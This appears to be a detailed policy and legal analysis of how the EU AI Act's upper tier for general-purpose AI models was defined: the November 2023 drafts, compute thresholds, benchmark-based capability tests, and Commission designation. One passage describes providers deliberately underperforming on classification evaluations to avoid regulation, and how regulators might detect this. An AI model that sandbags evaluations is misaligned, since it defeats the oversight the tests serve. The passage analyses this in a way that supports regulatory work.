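After the October trilogue, the negotiators still needed a test for the upper tier. In November the Spanish presidency, the co-rapporteurs and the Commission wrote four more texts between them. The presidency's text of 28 November is the earliest of these known to contain a compute figure, 10^26 FLOP, which is ten times the threshold in the final Act.

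The 28 November note is on the Council's website. The other three texts reached the public mainly through summaries by law firms and trade publications. Several of these summaries relied on the news site Euractiv, so some details remain uncertain.

### An upper tier without criteria

On 5 November the presidency turned its October outline into a legal draft and renamed the "very capable" models "high-impact foundation models". *A Deeper Look into the EU AI Act Trilogues* (Waem and Demircan, 2023) described these as the more capable models, trained with enormous amounts of data, and said that there were not yet any written criteria for distinguishing them from ordinary foundation models. Under the draft, the Commission would define and designate the high-impact models within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, after consulting the AI Office. Since the Act entered into force in August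 2024, the Commission would have had until February 2026.

The October note had been more specific, with training compute as the main indicator and a presumption for models above a threshold. Neither Waem and Demircan nor Kohn and van Neerven mention a compute test or the October thresholds for user numbers in the 5 November draft. In their accounts, providers of general-purpose AI systems had extra duties only in connection with high-risk uses.

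Providers of high-impact models would have had to register them in the EU's public database, assess systemic risks, undergo audits and adversarial testing, and report incidents. A company planning a large model in 2024 might have guessed that these duties would apply to it, but it would have had no rule for confirming this.

According to Akin's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), the presidency proposed on 7 November that the Commission alone should investigate breaches of certain duties on foundation models. The Commission would be able to demand access to a model, order the provider to comply and impose sanctions. Digital Watch's *EU Council’s Spanish presidency proposes governance framework for AI foundation models* adds that a scientific panel would advise on high-impact models and monitor safety concerns. The December deal kept the panel, although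 the tier was renamed. In Kutterer's summary of the deal, the panel still advises on the emergence of "high impact foundation models".

Parliament objected to leaving the criteria to the Commission. Kohn and van Neerven report that it wanted to decide such an important matter itself, in the Act. The demand was reasonable, because the criteria determine which companies have the heaviest duties, and Parliament has much less influence over secondary legislation. The presidency also had a reason to wait, because researchers could not yet measure the capabilities in question, as it had admitted in October. Parliament's side was somewhat flexible about detail. IAPP reported that Benifei suggested at a conference in mid-November that the negotiators might leave some of it for the AI Office to develop later, though he was speaking about governance and the tight timetable.

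### The co-rapporteurs' four criteria

Benifei and Tudorache responded on 8 November with a text for their colleagues in Parliament. It proposed four initial criteria for a high-impact model:

- the size of the training data;
- the number of parameters;
- the computing resources used for training;
- performance benchmarks, which experts still had to develop.

DLA Piper's *EU AI Act update* (2023) explains that the Commission would then develop a method for assessing the thresholds and adjust them as technology developed. This would have put the criteria in the law, as Parliament wanted, and left much of the measurement to the Commission.

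Accounts differ on whether the co-rapporteurs attached numbers to the four criteria. IAPP's *AI Act co-rapporteurs to pitch 'high-impact' criteria* described the criteria as "containing firm thresholds", while DLA Piper wrote that the Commission still needed a methodology for the thresholds. Neither gives a figure. The two accounts are not independent, since IAPP was summarising a Euractiv report and DLA Piper cites a Euractiv article for the same passage.

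The co-rapporteurs probably proposed criteria without numbers. The phrase "firm thresholds" in IAPP's short notice cannot be accurate for all four criteria, because nobody could set a firm pass mark on benchmarks that did not exist. IAPP may have meant that the criteria would be fixed in the Act. If the proposal had included a specific compute limit, a summary would probably have mentioned it. But this is an inference, and the proposal may have included a figure for one or more of the three criteria other than benchmarks.

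The criteria also overlapped, because compute depends on both the number of parameters and the amount of training data, which the first two criteria measured separately. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, as does training one with 500 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. A limit of 200 billion parameters would cover only the second model, a limit of 5 trillion tokens would cover only the first, and a compute limit would cover both or neither. Which models the rules covered would therefore have depended heavily on whether a model had to meet one criterion, several or all four. Neither DLA Piper nor IAPP reported which the co-rapporteurs intended.

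### The breakdown of 10 November

The talks broke down before the institutions could settle any of this. According to Kohn and van Neerven, several governments spoke against any rules for foundation models on 9 November, in the Council's telecommunications working party, and Parliament's representatives ended the meeting two hours early. DLA Piper dates the breakdown to 10 November, a Friday, and Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, told IAPP that Parliament's side had "left the room" that day. Members of Parliament don't normally sit in Council working parties, so the governments probably objected at one meeting on Thursday and Parliament's side walked out of another on Friday. France, Germany and Italy preferred self-regulation through a code of conduct. Opponents called the tiers a "regulation within regulation", meaning that a law built around the risks of particular uses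 would now contain a separate regime for the technology itself. This objection applied to any binding duties on models, so a better threshold could not have answered it. Zenner said he would have put the Act's chances at 10 per cent at most that Friday, but thought them about even by the following Wednesday.

### The Commission's text of 19 November

The Commission circulated a compromise on 19 November. It kept the tiers but replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", which Kohn and van Neerven thought meant much the same. The upper tier now consisted of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk.

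The term "systemic risk" had already appeared in the October outline and the 5 November draft, as something that providers in the upper tier had to assess. The Commission made it the reason for being in the tier. This may have been an attempt to meet the objection about a regulation within a regulation, because the rest of the Act already sorted AI by risk. Kutterer describes the result as a new risk category alongside the Act's existing ones. The presidency later defended the other change of name in a similar way, writing that rules for general-purpose AI models kept the approach technology-neutral.

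Compute was again the test. Kohn and van Neerven report that the Commission would "initially" measure systemic risk by computing power, but neither they nor DLA Piper give a threshold. In January 2024 Kutterer noted that the Commission proposals that had guided the deal were not publicly available. The text may have contained 10^26, another number or a blank space for the number.

The other innovation was codes of practice, which would spell out how providers could meet their duties. DLA Piper saw them as a response to the three governments that wanted self-regulation. According to Kohn and van Neerven, the codes were non-binding and the text did not mention sanctions. In a working document of 24 November, members of Parliament accepted the codes on condition that they supplement binding transparency rules for all foundation models and that smaller companies, civil society and academics draft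 them.

Representatives of the three institutions discussed the Commission's text on 21 November. They reached no agreement, but the text apparently became the new basis for negotiation. Another technical meeting on 27 November ended without progress on foundation models, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* (2023).

### The presidency's revision of 28 November

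The next day the presidency sent the member states' ambassadors its own compromise, with articles on how to classify models. It told them that the proposal contained "only very limited obligations" and would initially classify models by two quantitative thresholds. In the Council of the European Union note, a model would enter the upper tier in any of three ways:

- it had high-impact capabilities, which regulators would evaluate with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks;
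- it had a significant impact on the internal market because of its reach;
- the AI Office decided that it had equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel.

The draft presumed high-impact capabilities if training had used more than 10^26 FLOP, and a significant market impact at 10,000 business users. (The document prints the compute figure as "10~26", with a tilde evidently standing in for the sign that marks an exponent.)

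On the assumptions that Heim and Koessler used for 10^25, a run of this size would have cost about $70 million in rented chips.

The presidency did not explain why it chose this number. It may have been following its October plan to base the threshold on the compute expected for the best models of 2024 and 2025. The more obvious precedent is the US executive order of 30 October, which used 10^26 operations for its reporting rules. Waem and Demircan wrote on 13 November that people in Brussels expected the order to influence the Act, for consistency with the United States. The matching number and the timing make American influence plausible, but the presidency did not mention the order when it presented the thresholds to the ambassadors.

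The draft combined the two positions from the beginning of the month on who should decide. The Act would set the initial thresholds, as Parliament had demanded. The Commission could then update them through implementing acts to account for better algorithms or more efficient hardware, so the governments would have kept a say in later changes. The draft was less clear about who would decide on individual models. One article gave the decision to the AI Office, while the next allowed the Commission to designate a model. This would have made little difference in practice, because the presidency wanted the Office to sit inside the Commission.

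All four of the co-rapporteurs' criteria reappear in this draft, but only compute triggers a presumption. The other three (the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, and performance benchmarks) are in an annex of factors to consider in individual cases, along with the cost of training. These criteria may not all have come from Parliament, since the presidency had already suggested in October using the amount of training data.

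### What "impact" and "systemic" meant

The presidency's revision applied "high-impact" to capabilities instead of a class of models, and defined it as at least equal to the capabilities of the most advanced models, as the final Act does. It defined a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" as a model with such capabilities whose outputs people might not know or understand when it was developed and released. The part about outputs echoes the October description of very capable models.

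The new name changed what a provider could argue. In October, the provider of a model above the threshold could try to show that the model was not very capable. Under the November draft, it could argue that, exceptionally, the model posed no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. A provider could admit that its model was among the best and still ask to leave the upper tier, for instance because of how it had restricted the model. However, under the draft's definitions, every model with high-impact capabilities was a model with systemic risk. The presidency did not explain how a provider could succeed with the argument under those definitions.

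Others took "impact" to mean a model's effect on society. Stanford CRFM, a research centre on foundation models, published a compromise proposal on 1 December that kept the presidency's two tiers and the label "high-impact". A model would enter the upper tier once it had demonstrated significant societal impact. Possible measures included the number of paying customers, applications built on the model and queries it received. The proposal would have required developers to disclose the training compute of every foundation model in FLOP, but would not have used compute to assign models to tiers.

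The researchers also wanted the AI Office to set the threshold and to be able to change it quickly. Like the 5 November draft, this would have postponed the choice of a number. They argued that governments should base scrutiny on impact, and that lawmakers should be cautious when so much about the technology was uncertain. Impact was difficult to measure, especially for open models, but the researchers thought developers could declare which models they built on, much as scientific papers cite their sources. They allowed for other measures if there was no satisfactory measure of impact by the time the Act took effect.

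### Which figure came first

The table compares the four November drafts.

| Date | Author | Name of the upper tier | Trigger | Compute figure | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 November | Spanish presidency | High-impact foundation models | Left to later legislation | None reported | The Commission, within 18 months and after consulting the AI Office |
| 8 November | Co-rapporteurs | High-impact foundation models | Training data, parameters, compute and benchmarks; whether a model had to meet all four is not confirmed | Not confirmed; probably none | Criteria in the Act; the Commission sets the methodology and adjusts the thresholds |
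| 19 November | Commission | General-purpose AI models with systemic risk | Training compute, at least initially | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| 28 November | Spanish presidency | General-purpose AI models with systemic risk | High-impact capabilities (presumed from compute), market reach (presumed from business users) or an individual decision | 10^26 FLOP | Initial thresholds in the Act, updated by the Commission; the AI Office or Commission decides on individual models |

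In the available drafts, 10^26 came before 10^25. The lower figure appears in the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), in a version dated 6 December, eight days after the presidency's note. It is less certain that 10^26 was the first figure proposed, because the Commission's text of 19 November could have contained either number.

It is also unclear who proposed 10^26. The presidency sent it to the ambassadors, but the Commission may have drafted it. The 6 December version has the same title as the presidency's annex and marks its changes against a "Commission compromise proposal v2", which suggests that the Commission was maintaining the text. Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* reported that the presidency put its revision to the ambassadors on 1 December, still without the support of France,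 Germany and Italy. By the time the trilogue opened on 6 December, the threshold had been lowered to 10^25.

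## Capability evaluations as a trigger

The Spanish presidency had turned to training compute because researchers could not yet measure capabilities reliably. Google thought regulators should try to measure them anyway. A model would then enter the upper tier based on its results on tests, such as exam questions or programming tasks, regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

The final Act is closer to this idea than the attention to 10^25 suggests. Legally, a model belongs in the upper tier if it reaches a certain level of capability, and exceeding the compute figure only creates a presumption that it has. However, the Commission has apparently not yet adopted a test for that level.

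### Google's crash tests

Google made the case for evaluations in its October 2023 position paper. It preferred to have no extra tier and to regulate general-purpose AI only in high-risk uses. If lawmakers insisted on a tier, it wanted them to judge a model by its outputs, much as safety agencies crash-test cars instead of inspecting how they are made.

Google gave the example of two models with the same training compute. One developer checks its data for errors and bias, tests the model for safety and keeps evaluating it after release, while the other does much less. A compute threshold treats the two models alike, although the first is safer. Google accepted that larger models tended to be more capable, but only if the architecture, training algorithm and dataset stayed the same, and developers were constantly changing all three.

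The example is a problem for Google's own proposal, because the two models might be equally capable. They would then get the same score on a mathematics exam, and a capability test would fail to distinguish them, just as compute does. A regulator would need to test how each model behaves with its safeguards in place, which is closer to what a crash test measures. Google conflated the two kinds of test when it wrote that benchmarks take account of safety features. If safeguards count in deciding which models belong in the tier, a provider could leave the tier by adding them, and would then no longer have a legal duty to maintain them.

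Google conceded that capabilities "remain different from risk", and that a weaker model could be more dangerous if someone used it in a high-risk setting or could remove its safety filters. It also admitted that performance evaluations were "not commonly established or defined".

Google proposed that the Act state only the objective of dealing with new risks from new capabilities. Voluntary codes would define the evaluations, the thresholds and which models were in scope. Google argued that any specific test written into the law would soon be out of date, and events have largely supported this. But the companies most likely to be in the upper tier would have helped write the test for it. Google also asked for an expert process with consultation, under an expert authority, which would have reduced this conflict of interest. It did not explain how a voluntary code could classify a company that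 refused to sign it.

Researchers without Google's commercial interest also prefer capability to compute as a measure. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) compare risk, capabilities and compute as measures a regulator might use. Risk would be ideal in theory, but estimates of it are still too unreliable. Capabilities are easier to evaluate than risk and are a better proxy for it than compute. Like Heim and Koessler, they regard compute as an imperfect proxy that is useful as an initial filter for deciding which models to examine. They would then use capability to help determine which models need additional safety measures.

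### Who writes the tests

Civil society groups had doubts about benchmarks before Google proposed them as a trigger. Mozilla warned in *The AI Act and Foundation Models* (2023), a letter sent to the co-rapporteurs on 10 August, that benchmarks go out of date quickly, that they cover only some of the risks, and that model developers often write them themselves. Mozilla wanted the AI Office to have enough resources and to consult evaluation experts with no current industry affiliation.

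Mozilla was commenting on Parliament's text, which relied on benchmarks to check whether providers met their duties. Its worry applies even more to benchmarks used as a trigger, because a developer that influences the test for the upper tier might avoid the heaviest duties altogether, rather than just lighten its duties by writing an easy compliance test.

### Why evaluations could not stand alone in 2023

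The co-rapporteurs had included performance benchmarks among their four criteria in November, but experts still had to develop them. Many tests already existed, but there was no agreement on which to use. In January 2024, Kutterer listed four prominent public rankings of language models, all of which had emerged rapidly. She also described HELM, a Stanford project that assessed models on seven measures, including accuracy, robustness, bias and efficiency. A model can do well on some of these measures and badly on others, and choosing which should determine its legal status is a policy decision. HELM had also had problems with cost and access to data, and Kutterer found that rules giving outside researchers access to the most advanced models were lacking.

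Test results also depend heavily on how the tester runs the model. A model may do better if the prompt contains worked examples, if it can reason step by step before answering, or if the tester lets it try several times and keeps the best answer. On programming tasks, much depends on whether it can run and edit code. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) reports that most of the best results on one popular benchmark came from elaborate prompting.

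Their own data contain an extreme case. They ran four benchmarks on 33 models, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reasons at length before it answers, came 31st because it kept reaching its output limit before submitting an answer. DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek developed R1, came fifth. The researchers warned readers about the fault, but a regulator relying on the raw score would have judged R1 much less capable than it was.

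Timing was the other obstacle, because developers cannot test a finished model until training ends. They can test intermediate versions, but the results may not show what the finished model will do. The presidency wanted outside testing before release, and compute, unlike evaluation results, could be used to identify the models early enough to arrange it.

### The legal condition in Article 51

Under Article 51(1)(a), a general-purpose AI model belongs to the upper tier if it has high-impact capabilities (ai-act-law.eu). These must be evaluated with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", such as benchmarks. The compute presumption is one way to show that a model meets this condition.

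A model below 10^25 FLOP can therefore still meet the condition in point (a). As worded, this does not require a Commission decision, which is a separate route under point (b). In practice, the provider of a smaller model would struggle to apply point (a), since the Act names no tool, benchmark or score. The Commission can supplement the benchmarks and indicators through delegated acts. Under Recital 111, in the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, benchmarks and thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk, which is a demanding standard for any existing test.

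Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This sets no fixed level, so a regulator has to compare each model with others. The definition doesn't specify how many models count as "most advanced", which tests to use, whose records to trust or what date to use for the comparison. Kutterer called the Act's definitions of high-impact capabilities and systemic risk "tautologically structured". The criticism is fair, although a regulator could avoid much of the circularity by naming a particular model as the reference.

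Lawyers also disagree about whether high-impact capabilities are enough to put a model in the upper tier. The wording of Article 51(1) suggests that they are, because a model "shall be classified" there if it meets any of the conditions. Hacker and colleagues argue that the model must also present a systemic risk as the Act defines it. Otherwise, they point out, a model with near-perfect guardrails would count as systemically risky just for being among the best. On their reading, capability tests alone would not be enough to classify a model. This reading fits the purpose of the tier better, but it is harder to reconcile with the text and would make self-assessment harder for providers.

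### A proposed test

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, began to study these questions after the December 2023 deal. Its initial internal study concluded that the questions needed more scientific work. Between September 2024 and June 2025, the JRC and the AI Office worked with a pool of 15 outside experts, who produced six reports. The report by Hobbhahn and colleagues is the one on high-impact capabilities. The JRC's editors stress that the reports do not represent the Commission's position.

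The proposed method combines several benchmarks into one score. The illustration uses four: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions with ten options), GPQA-diamond (questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour), MATH-level-5 (the hardest part of a mathematics test) and HumanEval (programming tasks). It works as follows:

- Testers run a wide range of models on all the benchmarks.
- They put the results on a common scale, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores does not dominate.
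- A statistical technique called principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the largest share of the differences between models. In the illustration this was 69 per cent, and the researchers interpret it as general capability.
- The regulator picks a reference model, and any model that scores at least as high has high-impact capabilities.

In the illustration, a model's score is the weighted sum of its four benchmark results, each written as a fraction between 0 and 1, minus 5.25. The weights are 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 3.27 for GPQA-diamond, 2.30 for MATH-level-5 and 1.98 for HumanEval.

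OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 73.5, 43.9, 47.6 and 90.2 per cent on the four benchmarks, which gives a combined score of about 0.98, or 0.99 with unrounded weights. After adjustment for scale, the benchmarks have almost equal weights, so the researchers also offer a simpler version that is close to a plain average. A regulator might well prefer this version because it is easier to explain.

To save money, they suggest testing models in stages. Under their illustrative cut-offs, a model that scores below 65 per cent on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests. The same goes for one that passes but then scores below 40 per cent on GPQA-diamond or 45 per cent on MATH-level-5. If falling short on either of these two counts as a failure, 11 of their 33 models reach the final stage. The cheap tests exclude none of the nine models in the sample that score at least as high as GPT-4o.

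### How a model can enter and drop out

The researchers used GPT-4o as their reference model for February 2025 and called the choice arbitrary. They thought OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic by July. Their data includes neither, but it does include o1-preview, an early version of o1, which shows the effect of changing the reference model in this way.

| Model | Score | Reference: GPT-4o | Reference: o1-preview |
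|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 3.11 | In | In |
| o1-preview | 2.79 | In | In |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.83 | In | Out |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.78 | In | Out |
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | In | Out |
| Mistral Large | 0.94 | Out | Out |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.52 | Out | Out |

Nine of the 33 models have high-impact capabilities when GPT-4o is the reference, but only two do when the reference is o1-preview, although the models themselves have not changed.

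A capability test can also put a model in the upper tier when its training compute is below the Act's threshold, as with DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek reported that the model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B. Of the two models, compute alone would put only Llama in the upper tier, while a benchmark test with GPT-4o as the reference would include only DeepSeek-V3. With o1-preview as the reference, DeepSeek-V3 would no longer qualify.

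Hobbhahn and colleagues accept this movement as a consequence of the law. They recommend updating the benchmarks and the reference every six months, and they expect some models to lose their status each time. In theory, a lower threshold could restore that status to older models, but they consider this unlikely while capabilities keep improving.

Hacker and colleagues object that a model can leave the upper tier because a competitor has released a better one, even though its risks and users are the same as before. They call this the "moving target problem". They are right about harms that come from widespread use, such as biased decisions about job applicants. The objection is weaker for help with building a weapon, because someone looking for such help may gain little from an old model if a better one is available. Hacker and colleagues also point out that if progress stalls, it becomes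 unclear which models count as the most advanced.

### How far to trust the scores

The ranking of the models is fairly stable. When the researchers added random errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points to the results, the new ranking had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the original (1 would mean no change). When they removed any one benchmark, the correlation stayed above 0.9.

Even when the overall ranking is stable, a small scoring error could decide whether the company behind a model near the threshold has the heaviest duties. Mistral Large fell about 0.05 short of GPT-4o's score, and another 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-diamond would have closed the gap.

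The data have other faults besides the DeepSeek-R1 result. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, is listed as scoring 73.3 per cent on the hardest mathematics questions, slightly ahead of o1-preview. The score is almost certainly either a testing error or one of the few missing values that the researchers estimated. They call the exercise a mock example with many known failures and say a real version would have to be much more rigorous.

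Benchmarks also become less useful as models approach the maximum score. The researchers would retire a benchmark once the best three models were within one percentage point of the maximum. HumanEval would have stayed in use under this rule, since the top three scores in their data were 97.0, 95.1 and 93.9 per cent. Yet they thought it might already have stopped distinguishing between the best models by May 2025, because mistakes in a benchmark can make a perfect score unattainable. They would let the regulator lower the maximum in such cases, but the regulator would then have to defend another judgement.

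Mozilla's concern about who writes the tests also remains. The full proposal adds SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench, which test how well models do longer programming and machine-learning tasks. OpenAI, one of the regulated companies, was responsible for three of the six proposed tests. It created HumanEval and MLE-bench, and it produced SWE-bench Verified by checking and selecting problems from an academic benchmark. This does not make them bad tests, and the researchers suggest that a multi-disciplinary expert group could oversee the selection and that the regulator could use hidden questions.

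A provider might also lower its model's score on purpose, by weakening the model on the relevant tasks or testing it in a way that understates its capabilities. Hobbhahn and colleagues would ban training on the test questions to raise or lower a score, and would use the regulator's result if the regulator got much better performance with the same methods. They also expect providers to want high scores, because low ones put customers off. This is plausible for public benchmarks, but a provider could advertise results from a favourable set-up and report lower ones from the official procedure. The regulator would have to run some tests itself to detect this.

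### What the Commission has done since

The European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* on 18 July 2025, shortly before the duties for models began to apply. According to Hacker and colleagues, the Commission assumes in the guidelines that high-impact capabilities are specific to the most advanced models and exclude generic abilities such as producing text. This narrows what an evaluation would have to measure but does not set the score at which a model would qualify.

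Another of the JRC reports that the European Commission presented in October 2025 covers the role of safety benchmarks in evaluating systemic risks. Other researchers have studied how to tell whether a model is general-purpose. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* proposes measuring models in four cognitive domains, including quantitative and logical reasoning, and combining the results into a single measure of generality. This could help decide which models the rules for general-purpose AI cover, but placing a model in the upper tier also requires comparing it with the best models.

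The Commission appointed its scientific panel of 60 independent experts only in June 2026, almost two years after the Act entered into force. The Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) lists model classification and evaluation methods among the panel's subjects. The panel's members may also evaluate models themselves, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. In October 2026, Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had referred to the panel's recommendations and to guidance for companies on how to evaluate their models and how long this takes. The article did not mention a benchmark or a score for classification.

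The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on models since 2 August 2026, and its powers include running evaluations, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (December 2026). Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and reports that one set of requests covered independent external evaluations, safety, security and monitoring after release. If the answers are insufficient, the Office may evaluate a model itself.

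These requests concern how providers carry out their duties, and a provider's answer does not by itself put a model in the upper tier. As of early December 2026, there was no public report of a model entering the tier because of an evaluation.

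## Designation by the Commission

The Commission can also decide to place a model in the upper tier. *Article 51* allows this if the model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" those of a model with high-impact capabilities, taking into account the criteria in Annex XIII. The decision does not require 10^25 FLOP or an agreed benchmark score, so the Commission can designate models that the other triggers miss. However, it must first notice the model and then justify the designation.

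### From platforms to models

The closest precedents are in platform law. Under the DSA and the DMA, a company takes on the special duties of a very large platform or a gatekeeper only after the Commission designates it, usually because of its user numbers.

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT under the DSA, making it the first AI chatbot to be designated, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* (2026). OpenAI had reported that ChatGPT search averaged about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to 31 March, more than three times the DSA's threshold. The Commission also had to decide whether a chatbot is a search engine. It concluded that ChatGPT is a hybrid service that qualifies because it answers queries, including by searching the web. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online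 safety regime* (2026) reported that OpenAI has until the end of December to comply. The designation covers the service and does not classify any of OpenAI's models under the AI Act.

A model that passes 10^25 FLOP enters the AI Act's upper tier without a Commission decision, whereas a platform that passes the DSA's threshold has no extra duties until the Commission designates it. The Commission needs to designate a model mainly when the model is below the threshold or its provider has failed to report it.

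The Spanish presidency's October 2023 outline already gave the AI Office a similar power for exceptional cases. According to Digital Watch, the presidency added the scientific panel in early November and proposed exclusive powers for the Commission, which could have delegated audits to independent auditors or vetted red-teamers. The provisional agreement, in an unofficial copy in Algolia's *AI Act*, let the Commission decide on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the panel. The final Article 51 keeps this wording and adds the reference to Annex XIII.

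### Notification and rebuttal

As the first step in the procedure, Article 52 of the AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. The notification must include information demonstrating that the model meets or will meet the condition.

A provider will often know in advance that a model will pass the compute threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* points out that training takes considerable planning and that developers allocate compute beforehand. If a company commits in January to a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP and starts training in March, it would probably have to notify the Commission in January, although the run will not pass the threshold until it is a third complete.

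If a provider doesn't report a model and the Commission finds out about it, the Commission may designate it. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* extends this to models the Commission had not known about. Finding them could be difficult, since the Commission depends heavily on what providers report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from The Future Society and other groups asking the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, including those about compute.

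A provider that notifies the Commission may argue at the same time that its model should stay out of the tier. It must provide sufficient evidence that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission is not convinced, it rejects the argument and the model belongs to the tier. Kutterer suggests that lawmakers allowed this rebuttal because so little was known about the risks specific to highly capable models.

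The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 make rebuttal difficult. As DLA Piper explains, the provider has the burden of proof and must base its case on the model's capabilities. Showing that its safeguards reduce the risk is not enough, because the Act already requires providers in the tier to have safeguards. This closes the loophole in Google's 2023 proposal, under which a company could have left the tier by adding safety features. A provider may also have to show that the model lacks dangerous abilities that nobody has yet observed, which DLA Piper notes can be difficult.

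A rebuttal would probably have the best chance of success if the model used a lot of compute but turned out mediocre. A company that used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model well behind the leaders could cite the model's test results. The Commission would have wide discretion in judging those results, and Article 52 sets no deadline for its answer.

### Alerts from the scientific panel

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, which is a reasoned warning from the scientific panel. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send an alert to the AI Office if it has reason to suspect either of two things:

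- a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level;
- a model meets the conditions in Article 51 for the upper tier.

The alert must identify a contact point for the provider and describe the facts and the panel's reasons. At least a simple majority of the panel's members must support it, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*. With 60 members, that means at least 31 votes, so an abstention or absence has the same effect as a vote against the alert.

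An alert doesn't bind the Commission. The Commission may investigate through the AI Office after informing the board of member states' representatives, and *Recital 163* mentions investigations as one possible follow-up. Article 52(4) provides for designation after an alert about a concrete risk, but doesn't mention alerts that a model meets the conditions in Article 51, although those are the ones about classification. This looks like a cross-referencing error made in drafting. It should make little practical difference, because the Commission can read such an alert and then act on its own initiative.

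The panel that can send alerts did not exist until June 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement* reported that its members serve for two years. By November, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was its chair and Nicolas Moës its vice-chair.

### The criteria in Annex XIII

Several of the measures that lost to compute in 2023 ended up in Annex XIII, where they inform the Commission's decisions on individual models. The annex's criteria include:

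- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data, for instance in tokens;
- the kinds of input and output that the model handles;
- benchmarks and other assessments of its capabilities;
- its reach in the internal market, which the Commission must presume to be high at 10,000 registered business users;
- the number of registered end users.

Parameters, training data and benchmarks were on the co-rapporteurs' list of November 2023. The two user counts come from the tier for widely used systems that the presidency proposed in October 2023.

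Articles 51 and 52 do not rank the criteria or specify how many a model must meet. Recital 111 calls only for an overall assessment. The European Commission can also specify and update the criteria through delegated acts, so it has some control over the test it applies.

A provider whose model the Commission has designated under these criteria can ask for a reassessment once six months have passed since the designation. The request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since then. The Commission has to take the request into account but does not have to reassess the model. If it does reassess the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months after that decision before asking again.

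The DSA makes the end of a designation more predictable, since the Commission may revoke it once a service has stayed below 45 million monthly users for a year. The AI Act sets no comparable threshold for revoking a model's designation.

### Flexibility and its costs

The main advantage of designation is that it can correct the errors of a compute threshold. DeepSeek-V3, for example, used about a third of 10^25 FLOP but scored above OpenAI's GPT-4o in the benchmark exercise by Hobbhahn and colleagues. The Commission gained the power to designate models in August 2025, and it could make a reasonable case for designating a model like this one while it is among the leaders. It could also consider how many businesses use the model, which neither a FLOP count nor a mathematics test measures.

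But designation is likely to be slow. In the ChatGPT case, the Commission only had to apply a numerical threshold to OpenAI's own figures, yet its decision came five months after the end of the period those figures covered, and OpenAI then had four months to comply. A decision under Annex XIII requires more judgement and probably more evidence. The delay matters most for models with published weights, because designating a model does not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

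Designation is also hard for companies to predict. A developer planning a training run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP knows that the run will stay below the threshold, but the Commission may still find the model's impact "equivalent". The developer may learn only after release that it must assess systemic risks and run the required evaluations. Hacker and colleagues cite earlier research warning that the Act's compute thresholds and undefined benchmarks could lead to "uneven, politically influenced designations". This warning applies even more to decisions based on a list of unweighted criteria.

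EU technology enforcement is under political pressure. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine against Google under the DMA. If the Commission designated an American model, the company and its government would have a specific decision to lobby against. The compute presumption is less exposed to this pressure because it applies to every model above the same threshold, so the Commission does not have to single anyone out. Companies can still lobby over the threshold, and there is no public evidence that pressure has stopped a designation.

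Recital 111 presents designation as a complement to the thresholds, for models that they miss. The delay and uncertainty may be acceptable for a few unusual cases, but they would be serious weaknesses if designation were the main route into the tier.

### ESM3, a protein model below the threshold

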